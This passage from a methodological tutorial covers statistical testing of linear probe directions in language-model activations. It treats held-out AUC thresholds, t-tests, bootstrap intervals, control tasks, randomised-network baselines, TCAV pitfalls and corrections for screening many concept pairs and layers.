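| σ₀ / √5, as if the five seeds were independent | 22–32% | 37% |
| σ₀, from the formula | 7–11% | 22% |
| 1.4 σ₀, widened | 2–4% | 12% |

Dividing the standard error by √5 is wrong here because the five seeds reshuffle the folds of the same sample instead of providing new samples. The five AUCs are therefore nearly identical, and their average varies about as much as each of them does. An earlier version of Hai and Li's code divided by √5. With 50 examples per class, that would lower the threshold from 0.595 to 0.543.

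The unadjusted formula also gave too many false positives, because the cross-validated AUCs in the sound combinations had standard deviations 1.17 to 1.31 times σ₀. Their average stayed within 0.007 of 0.5, so the scores were not noticeably biased.

The extra spread arises because the training folds overlap. Suppose two prompts in different folds happen to have similar activations. Each prompt's label helps to fit the direction that scores the other. If both are threats, each pushes the other's projection the right way, but if one is a threat and the other a warning, each pushes the other's projection the wrong way. The chance similarity is therefore counted twice. When a difference-of-means direction is fitted in a space with very many dimensions of equal variance, this double counting doubles the variance, which makes the standard deviation about 1.4 times as large.

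A single held-out split avoids this. Although the fitting labels affect the held-out projections, the held-out labels don't affect any projections, so shuffling the held-out labels gives exactly the distribution in the formula.

Hai and Li chose the factor of 1.4 to cover the largest spread they had measured in the sound combinations, with some margin. This factor made their test stricter than the nominal 5% and reduced the number of detections. In one experiment with real models, 176 of 216 results passed with σ₀ and 162 with 1.4 σ₀. The 14 results that passed only with σ₀ all came from datasets in which at most a tenth of the sentences mentioned a demographic group, where any signal would be weak.

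The factor may not carry over to other procedures, since Hai and Li calibrated it for one type of probe, with one penalty strength, on noise with at most 768 dimensions. A permutation test that refits the probe after each shuffle doesn't need the factor, because the shuffled scores are computed on the same overlapping folds as the real one and so also have the extra spread. With five folds, five seeds and 999 shuffles, the test takes about 25,000 fits, which is feasible for linear probes on a few hundred prompts.

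Cross-validation may also help the researcher less than she expects. Using all 200 prompts would lower σ₀ from 0.058 to 0.041, but multiplying it by 1.4 to widen it would bring it back to 0.057, and the threshold would be 0.594 instead of 0.595. The directions would still be better, because each would be fitted on 80 prompts per class rather than 50.

### t-tests and binomial tests

A t-test on the held-out projections compares the two class means. For classes of equal size n, t = d × √(n/2), so the researcher's d of 1.0 with 50 prompts per class gives t = 5 and a one-sided p-value of about 1 in a million. The test assumes that the projections are independent and that the class means are roughly normal. The normality assumption is usually safe at this sample size. The ordinary version also assumes equal variances, which Welch's version does not require.

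The most serious misuse is to run a t-test on the data used to fit the direction. The formula for t assumes that the direction was fixed before anyone saw the data. In the earlier example with 4,096 equally varying dimensions and no real difference, the apparent d was 12.8, which gives a t of 64. That would count as significant in any table of critical values.

In small samples, outliers are a second problem. The two concept pairs with four held-out examples each, which AUC and Cohen's d ranked in opposite orders, show its effect on p-values:

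| Concept pair | AUC | Exact p for the AUC | d | t-test p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and threats | 1.00 | 0.014 | 1.16 | 0.076 |
| Requests and commands | 0.94 | 0.029 | 1.94 | 0.017 |

The outlier that lowered d for warnings and threats also keeps the t-test from reaching significance, even though the two groups are perfectly separated. Running both tests and reporting the lower p-value for each pair would raise the false-positive rate above the nominal level, so a researcher should choose the test when she chooses the score.

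A t-test is a natural choice when each observation is a whole network. Jiang used Welch's test, with one accuracy value per network, to compare 8 separately trained networks with 4 others that lacked one component.

A binomial test on accuracy gives the probability that coin flips would get at least as many examples right. With a cut-off halfway between the class means, the researcher's direction classifies about 70 of the 100 held-out prompts correctly, and the chance of 70 or more heads in 100 flips is about 0.00004. This is roughly ten times the p-value for the AUC from the same projections, because accuracy does not depend on how far each prompt lies from the cut-off.

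The binomial test assumes that the examples are independent, that the cut-off was set without the held-out data, and that the chance rate of success is known. When the classes are unbalanced, 50% is the wrong chance rate. Tested against it, the earlier cut-off that reached an accuracy of 0.95 without separating anything would get a minuscule p-value. Comparing balanced accuracy with the values it takes when the labels are shuffled avoids this problem. Choosing the cut-off that maximizes held-out accuracy also invalidates the test, since some cut-off will do better than 50% on almost any data.

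### Bootstrap intervals

None of these tests shows how large the separation might be in the wider population of prompts. A bootstrap interval estimates this by treating the sample as a stand-in for that population:

1. Draw 50 threats at random from the 50 held-out threats, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Do the same for the warnings.
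2. Compute the AUC of this resample.
3. Repeat both steps a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For an AUC of 0.76 with normally distributed classes, the range is about 0.67 to 0.85. The standard error is about 0.048, which is less than σ₀ because the AUC varies less from sample to sample when the classes really differ. A range calculated from σ₀ would therefore be too wide.

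If the sentences come from templates, the researcher again has to draw whole templates. With few templates, the interval is too narrow because they rarely cover the full variety of the population. For a difference in means between five templates and five others, the interval would be about a quarter too narrow.

The method gives no useful interval when the separation is perfect. If every threat scores above every warning, the same is true in every resample, and the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00 whether there are three examples per class or 300. A bound on the error rate at a cut-off chosen beforehand is more informative. If all 50 held-out threats score above the cut-off, the true share of threats below it could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

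An interval from held-out prompts applies to one fixed direction. To include the uncertainty from fitting, the researcher can also resample the fitting half and refit the direction each time. She has to split the prompts before resampling, or copies of the same prompt will end up in both halves and inflate the score. Even then, the refitted scores tend to be too low, because a resample of 50 prompts contains only about 32 different ones, and directions fitted on fewer different prompts are noisier.

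A bootstrap interval doesn't correct a biased score. If the AUC is computed on the fitting data, the interval will be centred on an inflated value and will often exclude 0.5 even when there is no separation. The same problem arises when the score comes from the best of 32 layers, unless the researcher repeats the choice of layer in each resample and corrects for the selection.

### Why report an interval with the p-value

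With 9,999 shuffles, held-out AUCs of 0.76 and 0.95 would both get a p-value of 0.0001. Their intervals, roughly 0.67 to 0.85 and 0.91 to 0.99, show that the second direction separates the classes far better than the first.

An interval is just as useful for a borderline result. The AUC of 0.60 at layer 8 had a one-sided p-value of 0.04, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.71. The interval includes 0.5 even though the p-value is below 0.05, because the interval leaves out 2.5% on each side, while the one-sided test puts the whole 5% on one side. The data are consistent with anything from no separation to separation almost as strong as the researcher found at layer 16.

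An interval is even more useful when the p-value is high. With 50 prompts per concept, an AUC of 0.55 has a p-value of about 0.19 and an interval from about 0.44 to 0.66. That interval is too wide to conclude that the model doesn't distinguish the concepts, as people might from the p-value alone. Hai and Li, who write about audits for demographic bias, recommend reporting such a result as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased". With 5,000 independent prompts per concept, an AUC of 0.505 would also have a p-value of about 0.19, but its interval would run from 0.494 to 0.516. This would be good evidence that the direction hardly separates the concepts.

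## Choosing what the score is compared with

The permutation test on threats and warnings rejects the hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the activations. An AUC of 0.76 still has many other possible explanations. The threats may be shorter than the warnings, a network with random weights may separate the same prompts, or almost any two sets of prompts may separate this well. To rule out one of these explanations, the researcher needs to know what score it would produce on its own, and shuffling the labels doesn't measure that.

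| Comparison | How to build it | What a higher real score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the labels at random and recompute the score | The activations carry some information about the labels |
| Text-only features | Train a classifier on lengths, word counts and similar features | The activations separate the classes better than these features do |
| Control task | Give each word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe | The probe does more than recognise words |
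| Randomised networks | Run the same text through copies of the network with random weights | Training contributed to the separation |
| Random directions | Project the same activations onto directions chosen without the labels | The fitted direction is better than an arbitrary one |
| Unrelated concept pairs | Repeat the whole procedure for other pairs | This pair separates more than two concepts usually do |

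### A pair that differs in length

Suppose another of the researcher's 190 pairs is requests and commands. Her requests tend to be longer because polite phrasing adds words. Of the 50 held-out requests, 40 have at least ten words, while only 10 of the 50 held-out commands do. Suppose also that the projections depend only on length. For both requests and commands, the projections of long prompts have a mean of 2 and those of short prompts have a mean of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 at each length.

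A long prompt then projects above a short one with probability Φ(2/√2), or 0.92. Of the 2,500 comparisons between a request and a command, 1,600 involve a long request and a short command, 100 involve a short request and a long command, and 800 involve two prompts from the same length group. The expected AUC is

(1,600 × 0.92 + 100 × 0.08 + 800 × 0.5) / 2,500 = 0.75

If a researcher shuffles all the labels freely, an AUC of 0.75 has a p-value below 1 in 100,000, even though the direction has nothing to do with requests or commands.

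A length-matched comparison uses only the 800 comparisons within a length group. Suppose the request has the higher projection in 392 of them, which gives an AUC of 0.49. The null standard deviation is about 0.073, so the p-value is about 0.55. She can reach the same conclusion by shuffling labels only within each length group and computing the AUC over all 2,500 comparisons. The shuffled scores then centre on about 0.75 instead of 0.5, so her observed score is typical of them.

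This result doesn't show that the model treats requests and commands alike, because the 95% interval for the matched AUC runs from about 0.35 to 0.63 and a modest separation is still possible. She also fitted the direction on prompts that differed in length, which may have hidden a weaker difference between requests and commands. She would need to refit on matched prompts to find out. Matching loses little precision if she plans for it. With 25 long and 25 short prompts for each concept, the null standard deviation of the matched AUC would be 0.058, the same as for an ordinary comparison of 50 requests with 50 commands.

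Two length groups are enough here only because length makes no further difference within each group in this example. *Excess Separability* sorts its prompts into ten bands by token count, then discards prompts until both sets have the same distribution across the bands.

Whether length is a confound also depends on the claim. If requests are longer in the text that a monitor will process, a direction that tracks length will help find them. But it will fail on short requests, and it doesn't support the claim that the model represents politeness or authority.

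Researchers can match texts on more than length. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) used 30,000 short passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, as templates. A language model imitated the structure of a template twice, once with a concept such as ambition present and once with it absent. The researchers kept only the pairs whose two passages got opposite labels from a separate classifier. They tested probes on the last token in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations, like the model in the running example. Accuracy was well above 50% at every layer except the input embeddings, where it was close to 50%.

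The paired sentences match in structure but not in vocabulary. One pair contrasts "I aim to reach a million followers this year" with "I need the followers to see this". A classifier could learn that "aim" and "reach" go with ambition. The low accuracy at the embeddings doesn't rule this out, because the embedding of the last token contains no information about the earlier words. Abdelwahab and colleagues also trained probes on randomised labels, but a probe that relied on "aim" would outperform those too.

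### Text-only features

A classifier trained on the text alone tests for leaks of this kind directly. The researcher gives it the same fitting prompts and scores it on the same held-out prompts. *Excess Separability* combines four kinds of features for this purpose:

- simple measurements such as the number of tokens, the share of digits and the mean word length
- the frequencies of short strings of characters
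- the average of the prompt's input vectors, before any layer has processed them
- the probabilities that a different language model assigns to the text

A baseline classifier with no access to the model can expose a badly built dataset. According to *Excess Separability*, earlier work found that such classifiers did well on several popular benchmarks for detecting whether a model had trained on a text. The texts inside and outside the training data came from different periods, so they differed in topic and style. A probe on the model's activations could use the same differences.

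Beating the baseline supports only a relative claim. Everything in the activations comes from the text, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could match any probe. If the researcher's direction reaches 0.76 and a classifier based on length and word counts reaches 0.60, she can conclude that the difference is easier to read from the activations than from those features, but not that the text lacks the information.

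Adding text features to a baseline can make it easier to beat. *Excess Separability* shows this in a simulation with no real effect, where the test statistic was the probe's largest advantage over the baseline at any layer. The test gave false positives 3% of the time with 96 baseline features and 99% of the time with 1,200. A classifier with more features has more weights to estimate from the same examples, so the baseline's accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570 and the activations looked better by comparison. A researcher can guard against this by running several small baselines, such as length alone and word counts alone, and comparing the probe's score with the best of them.

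### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may also score well because it has learned the task itself from the labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe uses activations from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories.

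In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 tags, drawn at random roughly in the proportions of the real tags, and keeps that tag at every occurrence. If "dog" gets the adverb tag, for example, it is tagged as an adverb everywhere. Ordinary label shuffling would instead give each occurrence its own random tag, leaving nothing to learn. A probe can do well on the control task's held-out sentences by recognising words that appeared in training, even though the tags are unrelated to grammar.

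Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network gained 0.1 points on the real task, but it was also much better at memorising arbitrary tags, so the gain is not evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech in a nonlinear way. Dropout, a popular method for reducing overfitting, did not consistently improve selectivity, but reducing the hidden layer to 10 units did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

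Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4). Someone who compared only accuracies might conclude that the first layer represents grammar better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe with both the linguistic task and the control task.

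*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Low selectivity doesn't necessarily mean that a probe memorised the real tags, because a probe that can memorise 92.8% of arbitrary tags may use different information to predict the real ones.

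A control task for the researcher's independent prompts needs something that recurs in both halves of the data. If she had filled each of 50 templates in 20 ways, she could label each template by coin flip and split the sentences at random. A high held-out AUC on these labels would show that her probe can recognise templates.

### Randomised networks

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training. To isolate it, the researcher can run the same prompts through copies of the network with random weights, then fit and score a direction in each copy. She can then calculate a p-value from the rank of the trained network's score among the scores from the copies, as in a permutation test.

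*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* did this in three experiments, each with 100 randomised networks. The lowest possible p-value was therefore 1/101, or about 0.01.

In the sentiment experiment, linear probes classified IMDb film reviews as positive or negative using activations from BERT, an early transformer language model, averaged over each of 1,000 sentences. At every layer, the probes beat random guessing by a wide margin, but their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of probes on the randomised networks. Even in a random network, the average over a sentence probably preserves enough information about its words for a probe to detect "terrible" and "wonderful". The trained network's advantage grew in later layers, though, so the result doesn't show that training contributed nothing.

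Probes for part-of-speech tags, again in BERT, beat a baseline that always guesses the most common tag, and their accuracy peaked in the middle layers. Only the middle-layer probes also beat those trained on the randomised networks, and by a much smaller margin.

In the third experiment, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The randomised copies kept the trained input embeddings and had random weights only in the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone could predict about 45% of the variance in the coordinates (an R² of about 0.45). Random layers lowered the R² to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the gap was about 25 times the standard deviation among the randomised networks.

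The gap is 25 standard deviations mainly because the randomised networks had almost the same scores. Someone who compared the final layer only with guessing would have concluded that the layers had added geographical information that was mostly present in the embeddings.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cautions against treating a failed test as proof that the information is absent. Most layers of BERT did not outperform the randomised networks on parts of speech, but much of that information is already linearly available from the word vectors and is preserved by random layers. The test measures how much the trained network adds, which doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants to read parts of speech from activations.

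The comparison tests different things depending on which weights are random. Randomising all of them tests whether training mattered. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the other weights, as in the Pythia experiment, tests whether the trained layers add anything to the word vectors. Randomising a single layer tests that layer's contribution, and using a partly trained copy can show whether the separation appeared late in training. For threats and warnings, keeping the embeddings is usually more informative, because the researcher wants to know whether the network represents more than the meanings of individual words.

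When a trained network is compared with randomised ones, the p-value covers variation in the random weights but not in the prompts. All the networks process the same text, so even 1,000 randomised networks would not make up for a small set of prompts. To claim that the trained network's advantage would recur for new threats and warnings, a researcher also has to resample the prompts and recompute the gap.

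### Random directions

To compare the score with that of a random direction, the researcher keeps the network and the labels and changes only the vector onto which she projects the activations. She can draw 4,096 numbers from a normal distribution, treat them as a direction and compute the AUC. Since the sign of a random direction is arbitrary, she should compare how far each AUC is from 0.5.

How hard random directions are to beat depends on how the activations vary. If the activations varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, a typical random direction would capture about 1/64 of the distance between the class means, since √4,096 = 64. A true distance of 1.41 would shrink to a Cohen's d of about 0.02, and almost any fitted direction would score higher. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which is one reason random directions can separate the classes better than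 this. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, random directions averaged an AUC of 0.599.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists randomly rotating the activations as a comparison. If the researcher keeps her direction fixed, this is equivalent to choosing a random direction. If she refits the difference of means after the rotation, the direction rotates with the activations and the AUC doesn't change, so the comparison is useless for testing a claim about separation.

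A more demanding comparison uses directions fitted to shuffled labels and scored with the real labels. Such a direction is a combination of real activations, so it tends to point where they vary most. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) adds a direction for a concept such as intention to a model's activations and checks whether the model's judgments of blame change. It compares this direction with a random one and a shuffled-label one, both of the same length and added to the same layer with the same sign. Without this matching, one direction might have a larger effect only because it changed the activations more.

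### Random concepts and the TCAV test

A well-known test from image recognition repeatedly compares a concept with random examples. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) fit a linear classifier to separate the activations of images showing a concept, such as stripes, from those of random images. For each zebra photograph, they then compute whether a tiny step along the resulting direction would raise the network's output for "zebra". The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra photographs for which it would. The score measures the output's sensitivity to a direction rather than the separation of two classes, but it needs a comparison for the same reason, since two sets of random images also produce a direction with a TCAV score.

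To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues repeat the fit with many different sets of random images, typically 500, and use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. If the scores have a mean m and a standard deviation s over N sets, then

t = (m − 0.5) / (s / √N)

The number of random sets is up to the researcher, and it can determine the result. Suppose the striped images give a mean score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10:

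| Random sets | Standard error | t | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.018 | 1.10 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.0045 | 4.47 | 0.00001 |

The network, the striped images and the zebra images are the same in every row. *α-TCAV* (2026) points out that the score varies with the concept examples and the class images as well as with the random images. The repeated runs vary only the random images, so the p-value does not show whether another set of striped images would give a similar score.

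The t-test also has the wrong null hypothesis for this purpose. It tests whether the mean is exactly 0.5, which is rarely true even for a meaningless concept. Suppose someone replaces the striped images with arbitrary ones, and the true means for such concepts are spread around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 500 random sets for each concept, about 93% of these meaningless concepts would be significant at the 0.05 level. About 84% would have scores at least as far from 0.5 as 0.52 is, so a score of 0.52 would be ordinary among them.

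The remedy is to rank the concept's mean score among the mean scores of many arbitrary concepts. Extra runs per concept then make each mean more precise without automatically lowering the p-value. Dividing the random images into more sets doesn't help either. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes a procedure that splits a fixed supply of random examples into separate subsets and tests the resulting scores. More subsets give more scores, but each score is noisier because its subset is smaller. These two effects cancel if a score's variance is inversely proportional to the size of its subset.

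Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, found that the t-test can fail completely in practice. They chose concepts and classes that seemed unrelated, such as texture for great white sharks and colour for aprons, and counted every significant result as a false positive. TCAV's t-test was significant every time. They proposed a different score, which measures the change in the output after a full step along the direction, and compared it with scores for directions fitted to shuffled labels. For sharks, they tried both scores with three null hypotheses:

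| Null hypothesis | False positives with the TCAV score | False positives with the new score |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Random directions | 80% | 40% |
| Directions fitted to shuffled labels | 60% | 13% |

With either score, shuffled-label directions were harder to beat than random ones. After a correction for the number of tests, the new score with the shuffled-label test had no false positives. But the network might use texture to identify sharks, as Pfau and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the results they counted as false positives may have been real.

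These scores can mislead even with a better null hypothesis. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) compares concept vectors with vectors trained on random images, and still finds misleading results that are statistically significant. In one of its synthetic datasets, only triangles could be red. The concept "red" got a high TCAV score for the class of striped triangles, although the network probably didn't rely on colour, since it classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly. The direction for red was similar to the direction for triangles.

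They recommend checking how similar the vectors of related concepts are before interpreting any score. They also recommend testing several layers, because the results can conflict. The concept "cross" had a positive influence on one class at one layer and a negative one at another, even though classifiers identified shapes with over 93% accuracy at both. For image networks, they suggest plotting which parts of the picture a concept vector depends on, since a vector trained on stripes at the left edge may not apply to stripes elsewhere.

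### The other concept in the pair

The choice of negative examples can change what a direction means. Nicolson and colleagues trained vectors for features of skin lesions. Accuracy was only 50% to 65% when the negative examples were random lesion images. It rose to 60% to 75% when they were images without the feature, but the vectors for opposite features, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, then often became the most similar to each other. The researchers suspect that the shared negative examples caused this, and conclude that neither set of vectors supports meaningful TCAV scores for these features.

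A direction that separates threats from warnings leaves out much of what the two have in common, such as the mention of harm. If threats are compared with recipes instead, the direction could depend almost entirely on harm. It would probably have a higher AUC, but it would be worse at detecting threats among warnings.

Scores for unrelated concept pairs show the researcher what is typical. Her 18 concepts other than threats and warnings form 153 pairs. Suppose she fits and scores a direction for each pair by the same method and finds a median AUC of 0.93. Her 0.76 for threats and warnings is still far above chance, but they are harder to separate than most pairs, so it would be wrong to claim that the model separates them especially sharply. The rank of her 0.76 among the 153 scores is descriptive and does not give an exact p-value, because each concept appears in 17 of the pairs and the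 scores are therefore not independent.

She can also project the other concepts onto the direction for threats and warnings. If that direction separates complaints from compliments with an AUC of 0.80, it may track hostility in general. This comparison tests whether the direction is specific to threats and warnings, which a high score on that pair alone can't establish.

For an even simpler check, *Excess Separability* recommends splitting one concept's examples at random into two halves and running the whole analysis as if the halves were different classes. The halves differ only by chance, so over about 20 repetitions the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If low values are too common, the analysis has an error, such as a leak between the fitting and scoring data.

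### A baseline is also an estimate

When researchers subtract a baseline from a score, they often treat the baseline as a known number. But it comes from a finite amount of data, and its error adds to the error of the score:

Var(score − baseline) = Var(score) + Var(baseline) − 2 Cov(score, baseline)

Suppose a text-only classifier reaches an AUC of 0.66 on the researcher's held-out threats and warnings, 0.10 below her direction's AUC. The standard error of her direction's AUC is about 0.048. If she treats 0.66 as exact, the gap has a one-sided p-value of about 0.02. But the baseline also has a standard error, of about 0.054. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 0.072 and the p-value about 0.08. Because both scores come from the same prompts, their errors are probably positively correlated, which makes the standard error of the gap smaller. With a correlation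 of 0.5, the p-value would be about 0.03. If she resamples the prompts, as in the comparison of two layers, she doesn't have to guess the correlation.

The preprint *Excess Separability* reports a case in which the choice of comparison changed the conclusion. To detect training on benchmark questions, it compares them with reference questions that the model has presumably not seen. Its statistic describes how a probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. This accuracy can change even when the model has seen neither set, because the texts differ. The preprint therefore estimates that change from two groups of reference questions and subtracts it.

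The original permutation test shuffled the labels but kept the subtracted correction fixed. The preprint re-estimated this correction with different random splits in four audits of deliberately contaminated models. The correction's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled scores used to judge the result.

One result in the preprint had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once the test included the baseline's variance. A normal approximation explains the large increase. A one-sided p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a score 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. If the baseline's standard deviation is 1.36 times that of the shuffled scores, which is within the measured range, and the two errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(1 + 1.36²), or 1.69, times that of the shuffled scores. The same score is then 1.44 standard deviations above the mean,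 which gives a p-value of about 0.075.

No other result in the preprint was significant even before the adjustment, so the preprint reports no evidence of contamination in any model. Some of those models had been deliberately trained on the test questions, which suggests that the method lacked the power to detect contamination at those levels. The problem did not appear in the preprint's earlier simulations because they split the reference questions by the exact feature that made them differ. In real text, the researcher has to split by a stand-in for that feature, such as length, and a poor stand-in makes the baseline vary much more from one split to the next.

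## Screening many concept pairs

In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, they used a standard analysis to test each voxel (a small cube of the scan) for a response to the photographs. With about 8,000 voxels and a threshold of p < 0.001, about eight would pass by chance. Sixteen passed, including a cluster in the salmon's brain. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed.

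*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recreates the dead salmon brain-scan study with a BERT model that has random weights. It averages the model's activations over each of 300 film-review sentences and splits each layer's averages into principal components. It then correlates each component with the sentences' sentiment and marks those with p < 0.05. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.113 is enough to be marked, although it accounts for only 1.3% of the variance. The paper deliberately omits any correction for multiple comparisons and states that the marked correlations are not expected to survive one.

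A correction for the number of tests removes only results that chance can explain. In the same demonstration, a probe on the random network predicts sentiment with nontrivial accuracy. That result may well survive a correction, and it needs to be compared with results from other randomised networks.

### What chance produces in 190 tests

Suppose the researcher tests all 190 concept pairs at layer 16 and none of the 20 concepts really differ in their activations. At a threshold of 0.05, she should expect 190 × 0.05 = 9.5 false positives.

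The best of many screened pairs will look convincing even if the null hypothesis is true for all of them. With 50 held-out prompts per concept, the AUC has a standard deviation of 0.058 under the null hypothesis. The highest of 190 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.73 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an AUC of 0.5 + 2.73 × 0.058 = 0.66. If a pair with that AUC were tested alone, its p-value would be about 0.003.

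If she also picks the best of 32 layers for each pair, she chooses from 6,080 scores. The highest of 6,080 independent draws lies about 3.73 standard deviations above the mean, at an AUC of 0.72. Scores from different layers are not independent, since each layer builds on the activations of the one before. If all 32 layers gave identical scores, the best AUC would stay at 0.66, so the true figure lies between 0.66 and 0.72.

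Smaller searches can also produce false positives. When Hai and Li ran groups of 24 tests on pure noise, 83% to 95% of the groups had at least one false positive. If the tests were independent and had an exact 5% error rate, 71% would. Most of the difference arises because their uncalibrated test had an error rate above 5%. Using the widened null distribution and correcting for 24 tests reduced the chance of any false positive in a group to 3% or less.

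### Picking the best layer

Choosing the best layer is a search even if the researcher studies only one pair. With no real separation, the best of 32 independent layers would have an AUC of 0.62 on average.

Choosing the best layer also inflates real separations. Suppose the true AUC for threats and warnings were 0.76 at every layer, with a standard error of 0.048. If the errors at 32 layers were independent, the best layer's AUC would average 0.86. If the errors of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.9, it would average only 0.79. A researcher therefore can't calculate the inflation from the number of layers alone, because it also depends heavily on how correlated their errors are.

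The study of medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, shows both effects. Its shuffled-label scores averaged 0.488 but reached 0.622, which illustrates the first. With real labels, the study tested its probes on two further sets of questions, first at a layer it had already chosen and then at the best layer for each set. Using the best layer raised the average AUC from 0.65 to 0.67 on one set and from 0.56 to 0.59 on the other.

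The rule for choosing a layer had a larger effect on one of the study's main results. The researchers trained probes on textbook-style questions and tested them on the same facts in three other writing styles. When they chose the best layer separately for each style, the AUC fell by an average of 0.095. When they chose each model's layer using only the textbook questions, it fell by an average of 0.160. The second figure is more relevant to someone who must choose a layer before seeing the new style. The study reports both figures, and both support its conclusion that changing the writing style lowers the AUC less than switching to a different exam, which lowers it by 0.21.

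The simplest remedy is to choose the layer using data that don't contribute to the reported score. Liu, Zhan and colleagues did this in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026), which tests whether directions for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm change what a model writes. For each model, they compared three candidate layers on a separate validation set and picked one to use in all the main experiments.

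### Four ways to correct

A researcher who runs a family of tests can control either of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive, with the share counted as zero if there are none.

The four procedures below take m p-values sorted in ascending order, p₁ to pₘ. The first two control the family-wise error rate at α, and the last two control the false discovery rate at q.

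- **Bonferroni** accepts every result with a p-value of at most α/m.
- **Holm** compares p₁ with α/m, p₂ with α/(m − 1), p₃ with α/(m − 2), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and accepts only the results before it.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg** finds the largest rank i for which pᵢ ≤ iq/m and accepts the results ranked 1 to i.
- **Benjamini–Yekutieli** does the same after dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

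Bonferroni works because each true null hypothesis has a probability of at most α/m of producing a false positive. There are at most m true null hypotheses, so the probability of any false positive is at most α, no matter how the tests depend on each other.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee with looser thresholds. Suppose m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. Before its first false positive, the method can have rejected at most the m − m₀ false null hypotheses, so its threshold at that step is at most α/m₀. A false positive therefore requires at least one true null hypothesis to have a p-value of at most α/m₀, which happens with probability at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α.

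Benjamini–Hochberg estimates the share of false positives among the results that pass a p-value threshold. With m tests, a threshold of t lets through at most about mt false positives on average. If i results pass, the estimated share is mt/i, which is at most the target rate q when t is at most iq/m.

Suppose the four smallest of the researcher's 190 p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0007 and 0.012, and the rest are above all their thresholds. With α and q both set to 0.05, the procedures use these thresholds:

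| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00026 | 0.00026 | 0.00026 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.00026 | 0.00026 | 0.00053 | 0.00009 |
| 3 | 0.0007 | 0.00026 | 0.00027 | 0.00079 | 0.00014 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.00026 | 0.00027 | 0.00105 | 0.00018 |
| Pairs accepted | | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Holm always accepts at least as many results as Bonferroni, but it gains little here because its threshold barely rises until many pairs have passed. Benjamini–Yekutieli accepts nothing, even though it controls the more lenient error rate. For 190 tests, its divisor is 5.83, so it can accept more than Bonferroni only if at least six pairs pass.

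The 5% in Benjamini–Hochberg is a limit on the false share of accepted pairs, averaged over many screens, so it doesn't mean each of the three accepted pairs has a 5% chance of being false. If no pair in a screen really separates, every accepted pair is false, and the procedure limits the chance of accepting even one to 5%.

### What a correction demands of the data

For a single test with 50 held-out prompts per concept, an AUC of about 0.595 is significant at the 0.05 level. A Bonferroni correction raises this threshold to about 0.70 for 190 pairs and about 0.75 for 6,080 combinations of pair and layer. Running 32 times as many tests raises the threshold by only about 0.05 because the tails of the normal distribution shrink so quickly.

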